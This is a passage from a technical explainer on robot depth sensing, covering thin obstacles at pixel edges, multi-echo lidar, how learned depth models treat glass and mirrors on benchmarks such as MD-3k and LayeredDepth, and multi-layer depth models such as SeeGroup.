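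If the program averages each block, it repeats the squared-error calculation and gets 4.65 m, so it creates a flying pixel from correct data. Missing readings stored as zero make this worse, because a block that is half zeros and half wall at 6 m averages 3 m.

Sampling keeps one original pixel from each block, so every depth it outputs is one the camera measured. But if the alignment is random, the sampled column hits the pole only 30% of the time, and the pole flickers in and out of the image as the robot moves.

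Keeping the nearest valid depth in each block always preserves the pole, but makes it look at least 44 mm wide. Gaps shrink by up to one new pixel on each side, or about 30 cm in total at 5 m, so the robot may refuse a passage it could fit through. A single false short reading also sets the depth of its whole block. The widening is harmless for a railing, since the robot can't drive between the bars anyway. If 1 cm bars stand 10 cm apart at 5 m in front of a wall at 8 m, the nearest depth gives a solid barrier at 5 m, while averaging gives about 7.7 m and the railing practically vanishes.

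Taking the nearest depth is the safest of these rules for a robot that has to avoid collisions, as long as the program first removes zeros and isolated noise. Simulators used to train robots on depth images often add edge noise to imitate real cameras.

### Predicting two peaks and choosing one

A model can avoid the compromise by predicting a probability distribution with several peaks. In stereo, *SMD-Nets* (Tosi et al., 2021) predicts two peaks for each pixel, one for the foreground and one for the background. Each peak has a centre, a weight *π* and a width *b*, and its height is about *π*/(2*b*). The network outputs the centre of the higher peak.

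For the pole and the wall, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. If both peaks are equally wide, the wall's is higher, so the output is the wall's depth and the pole is missed, just as with the median. But if the network locates the pole to within 2 cm and the wall to within 10 cm, the peak heights are 0.3/0.04 = 7.5 and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and the output is the pole's depth. Either way, the output lies on a real surface. The choice of surface depends partly on how precisely the network can locate each one, which has little to do with which one the robot might hit.

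Bian and colleagues extended the idea to models that work from one or more ordinary images, with four peaks by default. Training these models doesn't require labels with two depths per pixel. Each label adjusts a peak in proportion to how well that peak already fits it, so a label of 1.5 m hardly moves a peak on the wall at 6 m. Ambiguous pixels therefore change the peaks' weights and leave their depths in place.

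On the indoor test set NRGBD, the change cut Depth Anything 3's average edge error, measured as the distance from each predicted edge point to the nearest true surface point, from 57 to 25 mm. Further training on the same data without the new output only cut it to 54 mm. Speed fell from about 37 to 33 images per second.

However, this measure can't detect an erased pole. If the model puts the pole's pixels on the wall, the points land on a true surface and count as accurate. The paper also reports Chamfer distance, which includes the error from true points to predicted ones. If it averages the two directions equally, as is common, that error barely changed on NRGBD (43 to 45 mm) and HiRoom (38 to 37 mm) and clearly improved only on 7Scenes (59 to 46 mm). So the method is very good at removing points from empty space, but the evidence that it recovers missing thin objects is much weaker.

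Diffusion models turn noise into a depth map step by step, generating one plausible answer instead of an average of all of them. *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes a model that works directly on pixels, because earlier diffusion models compressed the depth map first and the compression brought flying pixels back. Its developers say that it is slow and that its output flickers between video frames. *Pixel-Perfect Visual Geometry Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to video. In Bian and colleagues' comparison, the 2025 model ran at 0.4 images per second, and its edge error on NRGBD was 74 mm, worse than that of the unmodified Depth Anything 3.

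All of these models still output a single depth per pixel. The two-peak approach keeps a second depth until the network's last step, so a cautious robot could use the nearest peak with more than a small weight instead of the highest peak.

### Several echoes from one laser pulse

A lidar can do better because the pole and the wall reflect the same pulse at different times. *Multi-Echo LiDAR for 3D Object Detection* (2021) describes how objects along a beam can each reflect part of it, so the detector receives several echoes. The receiver can separate two echoes only if the surfaces are far enough apart in depth, and each nanosecond of pulse length adds 15 cm to the separation needed.

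When a laser pulse returns several echoes, the Hesai JT16, like many lidars, reports only one, the strongest by default or the last if the user prefers. Rife and Li explain that the last echo suits aircraft that map the ground through trees. On a ground robot, however, using the last echo would systematically remove wires and poles in front of a wall.

If two surfaces are equally reflective, the strength of each echo is proportional to the share of the beam that the surface fills, divided by the square of its distance. For the pole at 1.5 m and the wall at 6 m, this gives 0.3/1.5² = 0.13 and 0.7/6² = 0.02, so the pole's echo is stronger and the lidar reports the pole. For the 6 mm cable at 10 m with a wall at 12 m, it gives 0.19/10² = 0.0019 and 0.81/12² = 0.0056, so the lidar reports the wall. The cable would produce the stronger echo only if the wall were more than about 21 m away.

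The Ouster OS1 reports the two strongest echoes, so it could record both the cable and the wall. Of the remedies described so far, only this one gives the robot more than one distance for the same direction. The second distance is lost if the software converts the scan into an ordinary depth map.

### Detecting wires separately

*UCorr* (2025) notes that drones' usual obstacle sensors, based on ultrasound or cameras, don't reliably detect power lines, telephone wires and cables. Its method marks the pixels that belong to wires in colour images and estimates their depth at the same time. Colour images can help because a dark wire can change a pixel's brightness even when it fills too little of the pixel to set its depth.

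Other groups use different sensors:

- *Skyshield* (2025) uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images. Its developers tested it on steel wire 0.86 mm thick and kite string 0.33 mm thick, and it outlined them more accurately than two standard line detectors.
- *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a drone that detected and avoided power lines, and wires down to 1.2 mm, with radar alone.
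- *Saranga* (2026) put low-power ultrasound on a palm-sized drone, which succeeded in 17 of 21 flights among thin plastic and aluminium obstacles. These were at least 1.5 cm thick, so the result says little about wires.

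## Which surface a learned depth model reports

A lidar that reports two echoes can record both a cable and the wall behind it. A learned depth model usually works from an ordinary photograph and outputs one depth per pixel, so at a glass door it can report the pane or the wall behind it, but not both. Which one it reports depends strongly on its training labels, and datasets label glass differently.

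### How a network learns depth from one photograph

Pavlovic, Wandel and colleagues (2026), in *Marigold V2*, note that a single photograph fits infinitely many 3D scenes. A depth model predicts one of them based on regularities in its training images, such as floors receding and doors being about 2 m tall.

Training adjusts the network over thousands or millions of photographs to shrink the difference between its output and the depth label at each pixel. The network gets no separate information about what glass is, so if the labels at windows usually give the depth of the garden outside, it learns to output the garden's depth there.

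Many models leave the overall scale open and output depth only up to an unknown multiplier *s* and offset *t*. Researchers who test such a model first choose the two numbers that best fit its output *d̂* to the true depth *d* over all pixels *p* with a known depth:

$$(s, t) = \arg\min_{s,t} \sum_p \big(s\,\hat{d}(p) + t - d(p)\big)^2$$

The scores therefore measure whether the model has the shape of the scene right. A robot also needs distances in metres, which must come from a model trained to output them or from another sensor.

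### Who decides the right answer at glass

Depth labels for real scenes mostly come from lidars and depth cameras, which often record the scene behind a pane of glass, or nothing. In *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth*, Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues (2025) blame the resulting shortage of correct labels when models report the distance to objects behind a transparent surface. *Depth Anything V2* (2024), the paper on a widely used depth model, reports that networks trained on noisy real labels make mistakes similar to those in the labels. The model's developers therefore took their depth labels from computer-rendered scenes.

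A rendering program has the position of every surface, but someone still has to decide whether to record the depth of a glass pane or of the wall behind it. Wen and colleagues list datasets of both kinds. Virtual KITTI, a set of rendered street scenes, gives the depth of objects behind transparent surfaces. ClearGrasp and Booster, two datasets devoted to difficult materials, give the depth of the transparent surfaces. For their own synthetic data, Wen and colleagues modified the source code of the rendering program Blender to log a depth each time a ray refracts.

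Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses which surface the training labels record. Hypersim is a popular set of rendered indoor scenes, and its renderer samples rays semi-randomly within each pixel. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, whether a transparent pixel gets a foreground or a background depth is essentially random. This gives the network the same problem as a pole and a wall in one pixel, so its output can fall between the pane and the background or on whichever of them the labels give more often.

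The "correct" depth at glass therefore depends on the dataset's convention, as Xu and colleagues argue. Zama Ramirez and colleagues concede that reporting the depth of what lies behind the glass may not be a real failure, because the definition of depth is ambiguous there. They still count it as a failure for robots that grasp glass objects or move through buildings with glass doors.

Measuring the glass itself takes manual work. According to Wen and colleagues, the Booster team painted the difficult surfaces and then measured them with projected light patterns, which restricts the dataset to indoor scenes. Another group stuck opaque patches onto glass walls and interpolated between them, which works only for flat panes.

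### MD-3k: measuring which layer a model picks

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called MultiDepth-3k, or MD-3k, to measure which surface a depth model reports. The current version, from June 2026, has 3,161 photographs from an existing collection for glass detection, with one pair of points marked in a transparent region of each. Annotators recorded which point is nearer on the glass and, separately, which is nearer in the scene behind it. The benchmark uses order instead of distance because no sensor reliably measures both layers.

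In 1,783 photographs, the same point is nearer on both layers, and in the other 1,378 the order reverses. Suppose a glass pane runs away from the camera at an angle. At point A the glass is 2 m away and the wall behind it is 6 m away. At point B the glass is 3 m away and a chair behind it is 4 m away. A is nearer on the glass, but B is nearer in the background. A model that outputs 2 m for A and 3 m for B agrees with the glass, and one that outputs 6 m for A and 4 m for B agrees with the background.

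Layer preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\alpha = \text{accuracy on the background} - \text{accuracy on the glass}$$

A positive value means the model tends to report the background, and a negative value means it tends to report the glass. On a reversing pair, whichever order the model predicts matches exactly one of the two layers, so its accuracies on the two layers add up to 100%. The table gives results on the 1,378 reversing pairs for eight of the 19 models. "L" marks the large version of a model.

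| Model | Agrees with the glass | Agrees with the background | Layer preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2-L, tuned for indoor scenes | 69.6% | 30.4% | −39.2 |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% | −35.2 |
| Depth Anything V2-L | 65.3% | 34.7% | −30.6 |
| Marigold | 39.6% | 60.4% | +20.8 |
| Depth Anything V2-L, tuned for outdoor scenes | 36.2% | 63.8% | +27.6 |
| UniDepth V2-L | 27.3% | 72.7% | +45.4 |
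| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% | +79.6 |
| Depth Anything V1-L | 4.8% | 95.2% | +90.4 |

Only seven of the 19 models tended to report the depth of the glass: Depth Pro and the general and indoor versions of Depth Anything V2 in all three sizes.

Depth Anything V1-L was right on 96.6% of the pairs where both layers have the same order, against 98.5% for V2-L, so it isn't simply a poor model. But it almost always reports the surface behind the glass, and a developer who looked only at scores on opaque scenes would have no warning of this.

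A model that placed the glass clearly in 31% of the photographs and guessed the order in the rest would also score about 65.3%, so V2-L's score doesn't mean that it places 65.3% of panes correctly. The test also can't detect when a model mixes the two surfaces. In the example above, a model that outputs the background at A (6 m) and the glass at B (3 m) counts as agreeing with the background.

The three V2-L rows come from the same network with different further training, which suggests that their results differ because of the training data. The developers tuned the indoor version on Hypersim and the outdoor version on Virtual KITTI 2, whose labels give the depth of the background behind transparent surfaces. The shift towards the background is consistent with that, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two datasets differ in much more than their glass. Marigold also learned depth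 from Hypersim and Virtual KITTI, and it tends to report the background, so training on rendered labels alone doesn't guarantee that a model will favour the glass.

### A filter that changes the answer

Since the photograph contains light from both layers, a model might be able to give either one. To test this, Xu and colleagues scored two depth maps per photograph, one for each layer, and counted a photograph as correct only if both maps had the right order for their layer. Submitting the same map twice can't work on a reversing pair, because one map has only one order. Even a perfect map would then succeed only on the pairs with the same order in both layers:

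$$\frac{1783}{3161} = 56.4\%$$

The researchers got a second map by filtering the photograph before giving it to the unchanged model. Their filter replaces each pixel's value with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value. The result is zero in evenly coloured areas and large at edges and in fine texture. The software then stretches these values to the normal brightness range, and the model processes the filtered image like any other photograph. Such filters are called high-pass because they keep rapid changes in brightness and remove gradual ones.

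With the filtered image, Depth Anything V2-L's agreement with the glass on reversing pairs fell from 65.3% to 15.9%, so the model mostly reported the background's depth. DPT's agreement rose from 10.2% to 55.2%. Depth Anything V1-L changed little (4.8% to 13.6%), and UniDepth V2-L hardly changed (27.3% to 27.1%).

V2-L's two maps together scored 75.5% overall and 52.2% on the reversing pairs. The unfiltered map gave the glass's order on 65.3% of the reversing pairs, so if the filtered map had only guessed, the two would have succeeded together on about half of that, or 33%. So the filter does bring out real information about the background. The published accuracies imply that both maps gave the background's order on about 32% of the reversing pairs and the glass's order on 13%, and that each map gave the other's layer on 3%.

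The result shows that one frozen network can respond to cues from either layer, depending on which cues its input emphasises. It doesn't show that the network holds two finished depth maps, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it does. Other high-pass filters had similar effects. With a blurring filter, which keeps the gradual changes, V2-L scored only 4.5% on the reversing pairs.

Xu and colleagues present the filter as a way to probe models and advise against relying on it to extract layers. It works on some models but not others, and it tends to fail in low-contrast scenes and on textured transparent surfaces, where the details of the two layers mix. Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to decide, once for each model, which of the two maps represented the glass. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such labels, so it would have two maps without knowing which one shows the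 glass.

The filter also makes depth predictions less accurate on ordinary scenes. V2-L's accuracy on DA-2K, a test with mostly opaque scenes, dropped from 96.9% to 91.5%, and its average relative error on ETH3D rose from 13.6% to 17.7%.

A more conventional method did slightly better. It takes the background depth from Depth Anything V1-L, which is strongly biased toward the background. It then finds the glass with a separate detector and fills in the pane's depth from its borders. This method scored 75.8%, or 82.5% with the glass marked by hand.

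The first version of the paper, *Towards Ambiguity-Free Spatial Foundation Model* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), made stronger claims. It described the filter as extracting hidden depth and reported that the filter reversed or weakened the layer preference of every model tested. The 2026 version adds UniDepth V2, whose preference the filter left in place, and describes the effect as depending on the model.

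### Scores on the frontmost surface

MD-3k measures which layer a model gives. A robot needs the frontmost layer to avoid collisions, and Wen and colleagues tested ten single-output models on that layer. Their benchmark, LayeredDepth, has 1,500 photographs of transparent objects in places such as homes, shops, laboratories and streets.

The researchers drew lines in the photographs along which depth steadily increases, marked further points in front of and behind them, and sampled sets of two, three or four points. When they did the same on 30 rendered images with known depth, the order they marked was right in 98% of cases. A model gets credit for a set only if it orders all the points correctly. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right, but only about one in 24 of the four-point sets.

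| Model | Two points in order | Four points in order |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 85.34% | 70.43% |
| Depth Pro | 87.39% | 69.46% |
| MoGe | 76.76% | 58.92% |
| Depth Anything V1 | 78.02% | 58.88% |
| MiDaS V3.1 | 76.61% | 58.54% |
| UniDepth V2 | 77.03% | 56.85% |
| Marigold | 82.59% | 55.89% |
| Metric3D V2 | 80.31% | 55.14% |
| ZoeDepth | 74.25% | 52.73% |
| GeoWizard | 81.39% | 52.43% |
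| Metric3D V2 after training on synthetic glass | 89.53% | 75.20% |

The two best original models, Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro, also favoured the glass on MD-3k, but even they got the order wrong in about three of every ten sets of four points. Most of the models failed on clean transparent surfaces, often producing blurry depths that mixed several layers.

Wen and colleagues checked for mixing on rendered images with known depth for every layer. On transparent objects, Depth Pro's average relative error was 30% against the first layer and 28% against the last. When they compared each pixel's prediction with whichever layer it was closest to, the error fell to 18%. For Metric3D V2, the three figures were 31%, 27% and 16%. Choosing the best-matching layer for each pixel was bound to lower the error, but such a large drop fits their explanation that the output jumps between layers within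 a single transparent region.

The last row of the table shows the retrained Metric3D V2, which did better than all ten original models. Wen and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on rendered rooms in which random objects, or parts of them, had been made transparent. They used 14,800 training images, compared with the 16 million labelled images that *Depth Anything V2* reports for Metric3D V2's original training.

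This is the best evidence so far that training determines much of a model's behaviour at glass, because the network was the same and still output one number per pixel, and only the training changed. The new training images had consistent labels but also contained far more glass than ordinary datasets do, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels. The retrained model still got a quarter of the four-point sets wrong.

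### Newer models

Most of the models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier. In *GIFT*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones on Booster, a dataset in which the true depths of transparent objects and mirrors were measured by painting their surfaces. They used 228 images from 38 scenes, and 188 of the images contain such surfaces. The table gives each model's average error after fitting its scale and offset.

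| Model | Error on transparent and mirror surfaces | Error over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2-Large (2025) | 34 mm | 24 mm |
| Depth Anything 3 Giant (2025) | 61 mm | 28 mm |
| Metric3D V2 Giant (2024) | 71 mm | 43 mm |
| VGGT-1B (2025) | 74 mm | 33 mm |
| Depth Anything V2-L (2024) | 77 mm | 42 mm |

On glass and mirrors, MoGe-2 had less than half the error of Depth Anything V2, while Depth Anything 3 had only a fifth less. For all five models, the error on these surfaces was still 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the error over the whole image.

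Average errors of a few centimetres on Booster don't rule out much larger errors elsewhere, because its surfaces are close to the camera. Dividing the average errors by the relative errors that Fan and colleagues also report gives a distance of roughly 1 m. A model that reports the shelf just behind a bottle makes a small error, but one that reports the surface behind the corridor's glass door is wrong by 4 m. An average can also hide a few scenes with very large errors.

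*SeeClear* (2026), a method that replaces transparent objects in a photograph with opaque ones before estimating depth, reports less favourable results for the same models. In its visual comparisons, Depth Anything 3 and MoGe-2 often made transparent objects look translucent in the depth map, or gave them depths like the background's. These examples show that newer models still have the problem, but they were selected by developers with a competing method, so they can't show how often it happens.

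The 2025 edition of NTIRE, an annual image-processing contest, also used Booster. Four teams entered the single-image track, and their models had to get within 5% of the true depth after the usual fitting.

| Entry | Within 5% on transparent and mirror surfaces | Within 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lavreniuk | 87.67% | 82.13% |
| colab | 86.64% | 80.22% |
| PreRdw | 84.58% | 79.10% |
| IPCV | 62.66% | 62.70% |
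| ZoeDepth, the organisers' baseline | 45.21% | 60.23% |

The top three entries did better on glass and mirrors than elsewhere. All three treated the difficult surfaces specially, and Lavreniuk and PreRdw also trained on images from Booster. IPCV ran an unmodified Marigold. The results are therefore strong evidence that specialised training or processing works on scenes like the training scenes, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a new building.

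Lavreniuk's team painted over the transparent and mirror surfaces in its training photographs, then used existing models' depth estimates for the altered images as labels. Averaging the estimates from Depth Anything V1 and V2 gave better labels than using V2 alone. V1 tends to predict the depth of whatever is behind glass, but that doesn't affect the labels because the glass has been painted over.

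### Mirrors

MD-3k and LayeredDepth cover only transparent surfaces, and Booster's scores combine transparent surfaces with mirrors, so a good result on glass can hide a poor one on mirrors. Zama Ramirez and colleagues noticed in the images that the NTIRE entries could handle surfaces such as an oven door but still struggled with mirrors and water. This fits the frequent errors Karim and colleagues found in their mirror test.

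A mirror has only one correct depth, so its label doesn't depend on convention. But wrong labels are common, and they distort both training and testing.

Tests usually skip the mirror pixels that Tan and colleagues found to have no valid depth, so a model can get mirrors badly wrong without lowering its score. Matterport3D, one of the affected datasets, also offers depth computed from a 3D model of each building that merges many scans. This fills in some of the missing mirror pixels, so tests skip fewer of them, but the filled-in values can be wrong.

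If a mirror hangs 2 m away but the label gives the reflected wall's depth of 6 m, a model that correctly outputs 2 m gets an error of 4 m, while a model that outputs 6 m gets a perfect score. Training on the same label pushes the network towards predicting the reflection's depth. Tan and colleagues corrected the mirror depths in three datasets so that every mirror pixel has a value, then scored existing methods against both the original and the corrected labels to show the effect of the correction.

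Removing the reflection from the image is one way around bad labels. The colab team in the NTIRE challenge located mirrors and glass with a detector and refined the outlines with a second model. It then filled in the marked areas with image-editing software and ran Depth Pro on the result. Without the misleading content, the model can infer the surface from its surroundings. But the method fails if the detector misses the mirror, for example because its frame is outside the picture.

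Fan and colleagues trained existing depth models on real mirrors and glass without depth labels. They put a camera on a tripod and changed only what the mirror reflected or what stood behind the glass. The surface itself didn't move, so its depth should be the same in every photograph. They collected 353 groups of these photographs, 3,268 in total, and trained the models to give the same depth for the marked surface throughout each group.

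On its own, this rule would reward a model that gives the same depth everywhere. A second penalty therefore keeps the output outside the marked surface close to that of the original model. When the researchers left it out, errors there grew uncontrollably.

On Booster's transparent and mirror surfaces, the training cut Depth Anything V2-L's average error from 77 to 51 mm and VGGT's from 74 to 62 mm, while Metric3D V2's stayed at about 70 mm. The rule enforces only consistency, so it doesn't correct a model that places a mirror at the same wrong depth in every photograph. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy still depends on the original model, and MoGe-2 without the extra training was still more accurate than all three models with it.

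## Models that predict several surfaces per pixel

A single-output model that reports the glass door correctly still leaves out the wall and the person behind it. Computer graphics already has a format for storing all three. Shade, Gortler and colleagues (1998) developed it in *Layered Depth Images* to draw a scene from new viewpoints without rendering it again. An ordinary depth map leaves holes in the new picture because moving the viewpoint sideways uncovers surfaces that the map never stored. A layered depth image fills these holes by storing a list of surfaces for each pixel, sorted from front to back, with a colour and a depth for each.

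The lists vary in length, which saves memory. In a farmyard scene, Shade and colleagues allowed up to 10 surfaces per pixel, but the average was 1.24. Each entry takes 8 bytes, so an image of 320 × 320 pixels needs about 1 MB. When the software builds a list from several depth images, it adds an entry only if the new depth differs from the existing ones by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise it averages the new depth with the existing one. With a tolerance of 2 cm, the two faces of a 1 cm pane become one entry.

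Shade and colleagues already had the surfaces, from 3D models or from many photographs taken around an object. A robot has to estimate them, often from one photograph. Wen and Deng (2026), in *SeeGroup*, define the output of this task, multi-layer depth estimation, as a list of increasing distances for each pixel *p*:

$$\mathcal{D}(p) = \{d_1, d_2, \ldots, d_m\}$$

The list's length *m* can differ from pixel to pixel. At the glass door in the corridor, the list is 2.00, 2.01 and 6.00 m, so *m* = 3. At the door's steel frame, the list contains only 2.00 m, so *m* = 1.

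### Visible layers and guessed ones

Some models with layered outputs also predict surfaces hidden behind opaque objects. *LaRI* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts every surface the line of sight would cross if it passed straight through everything, including the backs of objects. For a wooden door, the layers would be the front of the door, its back and the wall of the room behind it. One network predicts five layers of 3D points, and another predicts which layer is the last valid one at each pixel.

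The hidden layers are guesses based on what rooms and objects usually look like. To make them learnable, Li and colleagues discarded 3D models with random internal parts, because those parts can't be inferred from a photograph. This and a filter for small objects cut the collection from 83,000 objects to 16,000. In tests on scanned rooms, the average distance between predicted and true points was about a third larger for hidden surfaces than for visible ones. The version of *LaRI* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 describes the task as reasoning about occluded geometry.

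A model's guess about the far side of a chair can help a robot hand reach around it. But if the model predicts an empty room behind a wooden door, that isn't evidence that nobody is standing there, whereas an image of an empty corridor through a glass door is. If the model's list of surfaces includes both guessed and visible ones, the planner needs a label showing which ones the camera observed.

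### Human judgements and rendered distances

To train and test models on visible layers, researchers need the true depth of each layer. Wen and colleagues could not measure it in real scenes, so their LayeredDepth benchmark relies on people's judgements of which point is nearer. Its 1,500 photographs, 956 of which came through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, show plastic, liquids and ice as well as glass. The researchers labelled everything themselves because they thought the idea of a layer was too unfamiliar for crowd workers, and they gave every line and point a layer number.

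The researchers sampled 1.7 million pairs, 4.2 million triplets and 4.2 million sets of four points from 5,406 lines of increasing depth and 38,392 points. Each photograph has about 2,800 four-point sets on average. Many of these sets share points, so one badly drawn line can spoil hundreds of them. The benchmark therefore has the statistical weight of 1,500 photographs, not millions of independent tests.

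Wen and colleagues retrained Metric3D V2 on rendered rooms from a set of 15,300 images, 500 of them kept for validation. Every layer in these images has a distance in metres, which follows the bent path of the light through the glass. To get scenes with many overlapping layers, the researchers allowed cupboards in the middle of rooms and bowls anywhere, and they added coloured disco lighting. Wen and Deng found noisy outlines around transparent objects in the labels. They also note that all existing models for this task were trained on these images, so any gap in the rendered rooms affects all of the models.

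### Three designs with almost the same score

Wen and colleagues trained three simple designs on the rendered images alone and tested them on the photographs. The table gives the share of four-point sets that each design put in the right order. A random order would score 4.2%.

| Design | How it produces several layers | All layers | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | One pass outputs several depth maps | 27.33% | 24.23% | 45.79% |
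| Layer index | The number of the wanted layer enters the network along with the photograph | 27.28% | 24.47% | 77.64% |
| Recurrent | The previous layer's depth map enters the network along with the photograph | 27.27% | 26.13% | 52.61% |

The designs tied overall, but the layer index did much better on layer 7. Wen and colleagues suggest that the index acts as an instruction to look through the glass.

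A model's initial training mattered far more than its design. In Wen and Deng's later comparison, a multi-head model without Depth Anything V2's training scored 25.32%, and one built on Depth Anything V2 scored 61.34%. Models seem to learn most of what they need for this task from ordinary depth training on millions of photographs.

The three original designs also share a weakness. During training, each missing layer in a pixel was labelled with the depth of the layer before it. A brick 3 m away therefore had the labels 3, 3, 3 and 3 m, and the network never learned to report that there was no further surface.

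### Why sorted layers produce broken maps

The multi-head design puts the nearest surface of every pixel into the first map, the next surface into the second map, and so on. This works for one window in front of a garden but goes wrong when two panes overlap.

Suppose pane A is 2 m away and covers columns 1 to 60 of the image, pane B is 3 m away and covers columns 40 to 100, and a wall stands 6 m away. If each pane counts as one surface, the sorted maps contain these depths:

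| Columns | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–39 | 2 m (A) | 6 m (wall) | empty |
| 40–60 | 2 m (A) | 3 m (B) | 6 m (wall) |
| 61–100 | 3 m (B) | 6 m (wall) | empty |

Only pane A ends at column 60, but all three maps change there because pane B moves from map 2 to map 1 and the wall moves from map 3 to map 2. The network therefore has to predict sharp jumps where pane B and the wall are smooth. With one map for each pane and one for the wall, each surface would stay in a single map.

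Wen and Deng argue that no fixed rule suits every scene, and that the best grouping may even differ between parts of one image. SeeGroup therefore lets the network choose which surface goes into which map, and a program sorts the depths afterwards if necessary. The network works in four steps:

1. An image encoder from Depth Anything V2 turns the photograph into a grid of features. At a pane, the features mix traces of the glass and of the background.
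2. A decoder extracts the most prominent part of this mixture. From it, the network predicts a depth *d* and a width *b* for each pixel, where a large width means an uncertain depth.
3. Another part of the network converts the extracted part back into the encoder's format and subtracts it from the features.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 on what remains, for four rounds in total.

### Surfaces as events along a line

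Each round contributes one Laplace peak, a curve with a sharp tip at depth *d*<sub>i</sub>:

$$L_i(x) = \frac{e^{-|x-d_i|/b_i}}{2b_i}$$

SeeGroup combines the peaks by taking the highest one at each depth *x*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \max_i L_i(x)$$

This curve is an intensity function, which gives the expected rate of random events at each point. For calls to a telephone exchange, it gives the expected number of calls per minute at each time. Here the events are surfaces, and Λ(*x*) is the expected number of surfaces per metre near depth *x*. A probability curve for a single depth has a total area of one, so the peaks for the pane and the wall can't each have an area of one. An intensity function can have a total area of two, so they can.

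Training raises the curve at the true depths. The likelihood of the true surfaces is proportional to the product of Λ at their depths, and a product is the same in any order. Its negative logarithm gives the main part of the loss, the penalty that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = -\sum_i \log \Lambda(d_i^{\text{true}})$$

Suppose a pixel has surfaces at 2 m and 6 m, and the first round predicts 5.5 m and the second 2.2 m, both with a peak width of 0.5 m. SeeGroup rescales depths during training, but metres are easier to follow. At this width, each peak has a height of 1, so its negative logarithm at any depth is the distance from the tip divided by 0.5.

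- At 2 m, the peak at 2.2 m is the higher one, and its term is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.
- At 6 m, the peak at 5.5 m is the higher one, and its term is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0.

The loss is 1.4, and swapping the two rounds' predictions doesn't change it. A loss that required the nearest surface first would compare 5.5 m with 2 m and 2.2 m with 6 m, for a total error of 7.3 m, even though both predictions are nearly right. If both rounds instead missed the pane and predicted the wall at exactly 6 m, SeeGroup's loss would be 4/0.5 + 0 = 8.

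The loss described so far doesn't penalise an invented surface. If a third round puts a peak at 3 m, it changes nothing, because the other two peaks are still higher than it at 2 m and 6 m. Wen and Deng therefore add a coverage term, which penalises every peak by its distance from the nearest true surface. The peak at 3 m is 1 m from the pane, which adds 1/0.5 = 2 to this term. The term has a weight of only 0.1, so the total loss rises by 0.2. A further term, gradient matching, improves fine detail.

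In a test with a smaller encoder, the order-free version put 69.03% of the four-point sets in the right order, compared with 52.68% for a version with a fixed front-to-back order.

### Better order, but not better distances

On the 1,200 test photographs, SeeGroup raised the share of correct four-point sets from 61.34% to 70.09%. Layer 3 is usually the first surface behind one pane, and layer 5 is usually the first surface behind two panes.

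| Points compared | Four points, multi-head | Four points, SeeGroup | Two points, multi-head | Two points, SeeGroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.34% | 70.09% | 82.56% | 82.62% |
| On different layers | 60.23% | 70.84% | 90.41% | 92.56% |
| Layer 1 only | 65.62% | 72.73% | 85.81% | 87.04% |
| Layer 3 only | 54.36% | 63.75% | 72.87% | 69.14% |
| Layer 5 only | 51.99% | 60.21% | 63.99% | 64.32% |
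| Random order | 4.2% | 4.2% | 50% | 50% |

The four-point scores improved on every layer, but the overall pair score barely changed, and the pair score on layer 3 fell. On layer 5 the pair score was 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The retrained single-output Metric3D V2 got 75.20% of the four-point sets right on layer 1, so SeeGroup has no advantage on this measure for a robot that needs only the frontmost surface, though the two results may not cover exactly the same photographs.

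None of these scores measures distance, because they depend only on depth order. A model that puts the pane at 2 m and the wall at 6 m scores the same as one that puts them at 3 m and 9 m, or at 1 m and 50 m.

A robot's brakes depend on the scale. Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and slows down by 1 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is

$$1.5 \times 0.2 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.30 + 1.125 \approx 1.43 \text{ m}$$

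If the model makes every distance 50% too long, it would still have a perfect order score, but the robot would begin to stop when the map shows 1.43 m and the glass is only 0.95 m away. The robot would travel 0.30 m while it reacts, brake over the remaining 0.65 m and hit the door at nearly 1 m/s.

Rendered images do allow a test in metres. After fitting the overall scale and offset, Wen and Deng measured an average layer 1 error of 9.82% for SeeGroup and 8.24% for the multi-head model. So although SeeGroup was better at depth order, its distances were slightly less accurate, on images from the same generator as the training set. Wen and Deng suspect that their smaller network fits the rendered images less closely, and that the noisy outlines in the labels also contribute.

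Xu and Huang designed Depth Any Seen to output metres directly. Without any fitting, its standard version had an average error of 19.2% over four layers of the rendered images, which would be almost 40 cm at 2 m. No comparable figure exists for real photographs, because nobody has true distances for all the layers.

### How many surfaces are there?

A model with four outputs also has to determine how many of them to use. SeeGroup can't switch a peak off, because every Laplace peak has an area of one whatever its width. Xu and Huang show that the loss is lowest when surplus peaks sit exactly on surfaces that other peaks already represent. SeeGroup's software then merges peaks that are less than 0.02 apart. If the duplicates are farther apart than that, one surface turns into several. Wen and Deng describe this as a common failure and show the back of a glass bottle split into two layers.

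Xu and Huang measured the problem with sets of points for which annotators had marked the requested layers as absent. SeeGroup returned a depth for at least one of those layers in 100% of the sets. On Xu and colleagues' MD-3k photographs, SeeGroup gave every opaque test point a second surface. The measure counts all extra surfaces equally, but their effect on a robot depends on where they are. If a brick wall 3.0 m away gets a second surface at 3.1 m, the wall only seems slightly thicker, but an extra surface at 1 m makes the free space in front of the wall look blocked.

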